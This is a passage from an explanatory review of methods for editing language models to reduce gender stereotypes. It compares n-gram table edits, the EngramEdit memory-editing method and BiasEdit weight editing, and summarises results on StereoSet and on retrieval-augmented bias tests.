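The network may even learn to compensate for the edited counts, an effect that is easiest to calculate for output mixing. If the mixture has to give "she" 80 percent to fit the text, and the edited counts give it 50 percent and have a weight of 0.3, the network must learn to give "she" 93 percent. If someone later restored the original counts, the mixture would give "she" 89 percent, above the 80 percent that fits the text.

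The network can't adapt to an edit made after training. It has learned to treat a high score for "she" as evidence that "she" comes next, and the edit weakens that evidence. The probability of "she" should therefore fall, but not to the level in the edited row, because the network has also learned the associations of "nurse" from the text. How far it falls depends on how much the network relies on the table for pronouns. The results for specialised tables don't measure this reliance, because they average over many kinds of words.

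A developer who wants the edit to last through training has to change the text too. Counting the n-grams in a rewritten corpus and training on it would make the table and the text agree, but would require the retraining that editing only the table avoids.

### Editing learned vectors instead of counts

Some recent models look up n-grams in a table of learned vectors. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, describes one such model, Engram. It stores vectors for sequences of two and three tokens, which are learned along with the rest of the network. A gate compares each vector with the model's current internal state and can suppress the vector if the two don't match.

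Nobody can read a stereotype off Engram's table, because each row is a list of numbers without individual meanings, whereas a row in COUNT contains "she" and a number. To save space, Engram also uses hashing, a calculation that assigns each sequence to a row, so unrelated sequences can share a row and an edit meant for one can affect the other. Engram does ignore capitalization, so an editor would have fewer duplicate rows to change.

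Cheng and colleagues tested what the model stores in this memory by switching the memory off after training. The model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on tests of factual knowledge but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. The test is somewhat rough, because the network had never learned to work without its memory. The results suggest that the model's factual knowledge depends heavily on the table, but they don't show where the model stores an association such as the one between nurses and women.

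*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits this kind of memory to change facts, such as a person's employer. The model it edits is LongCat-Flash-Lite, which averages n-gram vectors with the ordinary input vector. The model first writes several paraphrases of the sentence to be completed. The method then searches for a single change to the memory that makes the model give the new answer after all of them. It divides this change among the stored vectors that the paraphrases use, with larger penalties for changing short or common n-grams because unrelated sentences also use them.

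The last step works like a weighted compromise. Suppose that a sentence uses one rare and one common n-gram, that their changes u₁ and u₂ should add up to 1, and that the penalties are 0.1 and 1. The method minimises

$$(u_1+u_2-1)^2+0.1\,u_1^2+1\cdot u_2^2$$

which gives 0.83 for the rare n-gram and 0.08 for the common one. The total falls slightly short of 1, and in return the common n-gram hardly changes. In the real method, each u is a vector, and the program solves for thousands of edits in batches.

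The table shows results after 2,000 edits on each of two standard collections of facts. The middle column shows results for a simpler method that adjusts only the vectors used at the subject's name in the original sentence.

| Test | Before editing | Simpler method | EngramEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, edited sentences | 9.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| CounterFact, new paraphrases | 11.2 | 59.1 | 97.0 |
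| CounterFact, unrelated questions | 86.8 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| ZsRE, edited sentences | 36.9 | 66.9 | 97.3 |
| ZsRE, new paraphrases | 36.5 | 56.5 | 93.7 |
| ZsRE, unrelated questions | 41.6 | 36.9 | 38.3 |

For table editing in general, the most important difference is on paraphrases. The simpler method nearly always worked on the CounterFact sentences it edited, but failed on about four in ten rewordings, since a different wording often leads to different rows. EngramEdit had the opposite problem when an unrelated sentence used an edited vector. More than 92 percent of its new errors on unrelated questions involved such vectors. Even so, the model kept over 96 percent of its average score on six general language tasks after 5,000 edits.

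When Cai and colleagues switched off the changes to an n-gram memory that related to a fact, the model mostly went back to its old answer. Switching off the same number of other changes made no difference. This is strong evidence that people can edit an n-gram memory after training and that the model will use the edited memory. Their main experiments concern facts and general ability, not social bias.

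### Why a stereotype is harder to edit than a fact

A fact such as who someone works for has a subject, a relation and one right answer, so an editor knows which words trigger it and can check whether the edit worked. The association between nurses and women has no single trigger. It can affect a pronoun, a first name, a description of someone's clothes or the choice of which character stays at home, and words such as "midwife" and "ward" also contribute to it.

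Covering the possible wordings is difficult even for a fact. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, about 2 percent of the new paraphrases used none of the vectors edited for the fact they expressed, yet these accounted for half of the failures on paraphrases. An editor would surely fail to foresee far more than 2 percent of the sentences that involve a stereotype.

The goal also differs from that of correcting a fact, where one answer should replace another in every context. Balancing "she" and "he" after "nurse" means setting a ratio that applies only when the text gives no other clue. If the passage has already introduced the nurse as Maria, "she" should remain the likely choice. An edit that makes "he" equally likely there has damaged the model's ability to use context.

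Attempts to find where a model stores its stereotypes have had mixed results. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, trained a classifier to distinguish StereoSet's stereotyped sentences from its anti-stereotyped ones using the internal activity of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. A small subset of neurons contributed most of the information, but setting them to zero barely changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. The classifier may have relied on neurons that the models hardly use when producing stereotypes, or the models may store the same association in several places. D'Souza also cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues that reduced measured bias by suppressing a few attention heads, the components that pass information between words.

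### Editing the network's weights

If much of a stereotype lies in the network itself, an alternative is to edit the network's parameters, or weights. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, trained small additional networks, called editors, to do this. Given a batch of sentence pairs from StereoSet, the editors calculate a change to a few layers that should make the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally likely. They are also trained to keep the probability of the unrelated option unchanged.

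The table gives StereoSet's two scores for gender. The stereotype score is ideally 50. The other, here called the language score, measures a model's preference for meaningful options.

| Model | Stereotype score, before / after | Language score, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 / 49.4 | 93.4 / 84.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 / 48.6 | 94.6 / 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2 / 46.2 | 93.6 / 84.8 |
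| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 / 49.2 | 95.8 / 82.4 |

BiasEdit came much closer to 50 than most of the older methods in the comparison. Xu and colleagues describe the harm to language ability as small or absent, which is hard to reconcile with Llama 3's drop of 13 points. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also fell from 70.0 to 65.2 percent, although most of the other task scores barely changed. Llama 3's combined score on StereoSet still improved from about 53 to about 81.

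The stereotype scores probably overstate how well the method works, because the editors seem to have calculated each edit from the same test sentences that Xu and colleagues then used to measure bias. A fairer test replaced the key words in those sentences with synonyms. Of the 12 scores, one for each combination of model and type of bias, eight moved closer to 50, one stayed the same and three moved further away. Mistral's gender score went from 48.2 to 58.2, so the edit introduced a skew.

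Xu and colleagues also found that edits to the first layers harmed language ability more than edits to the last, especially in Mistral and Llama 3. They suggest that the first layers handle basic patterns, such as which words occur together, and that a change there spreads through all the layers above. Editing COUNT's table may carry a similar risk, because the table enters the network before the first layer. The comparison isn't exact, because a changed weight can affect every sentence, while a changed row affects only text that contains that row's phrase.

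### When reducing one bias increases another

Edits to weights can also change a model's treatment of groups that the editor never considered. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested BiasEdit and three other methods on ten models. After each of 160 runs, which targeted one type of bias (gender, race, religion or profession), they measured all four types with StereoSet. The combined score for the targeted bias rose significantly in only 20.6 percent of the runs, while the combined score for an untargeted bias fell significantly in 31.5 percent of the measurements of those biases.

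BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score more often than the other methods, in 72.5 percent of its runs, but its effects varied the most. In one run, it greatly reduced a type of bias it hadn't targeted, but the model's language score fell by more than 20 percent. Methods that targeted race lowered the combined score for professions by 3.2 points on average. Chand and colleagues think models learn these categories as overlapping patterns because writers often mention religion, ethnicity, gender and work together.

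Chand and colleagues' evidence for side effects is fairly good, since it covers many models and methods, but the exact percentages are less reliable. They used StereoSet's two-sentence items, and when Blodgett and colleagues checked a sample of these, they found none without flaws. Only 78 of the items concern religion, so a single changed answer moves that score by 1.3 percentage points. Chand and colleagues point out that this may be one reason the side effects on religion looked so large. They also edited the same layer in every model, while Xu and colleagues chose the best layers for each one.

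An edit to a count table should cause fewer side effects of this kind. Changing the row for "the nurse said that" doesn't alter the input for any sentence about religion that doesn't contain the phrase. This precision is also the method's weakness, because a table edit affects only the phrases that someone found and changed. A weight edit can reach sentences that nobody listed in advance, for better or worse.

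### What direct evidence exists

No published study appears to have edited an n-gram count table and then measured social bias in the language model that uses it. Brunet and colleagues changed co-occurrence counts and measured bias in word embeddings, as did McGovern. Magnusson and colleagues changed n-gram counts in a language model but did not measure bias.

The closest experiment on language models changed documents instead of counts. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, studied systems that search a collection of text and add what they find to the prompt. They gave the same finished models three versions of a collection: one with only stereotyped sentences, one with only anti-stereotyped ones, and one with both. The models then answered questions that the text left open. After reading that a man and a woman were late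 for a meeting, for instance, they had to say who the secretary was, and the right answer was "unknown". The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of anti-stereotyped ones. These are the results for gender in four of the 16 models:

| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Both | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
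| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Changing what a finished model consults can therefore change its measured bias without any training. Adding bias was easier than removing it, though. Stereotyped documents clearly raised the gender score in ten of the 16 models, while anti-stereotyped documents clearly lowered it in only four. With o4-mini, the score was higher with anti-stereotyped documents than with no documents. The effect was much weaker when the question contained enough information to answer it. Zhang and colleagues also included sentences from the test's own sources, which may have made the documents unusually influential. And because a model reads a retrieved sentence as part of its prompt, the result is weak evidence of how large an effect changing a number in a table would have.

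The missing experiment would take little compute for edits made after training, because Magnusson and colleagues have released their counts, code and trained models. A researcher could balance the pronouns in the rows for some occupations, change an equal number of unrelated rows as a control, and compare the same model's predictions with each table. Random differences between training runs, which complicate every retraining experiment, would not affect this comparison. It should include reworded phrases, longer passages and sentences that reveal the person's gender, because an edit that works on its own rows could still fail or do harm in all of these. Testing edits made before training would take more compute, because it would require repeated training runs.
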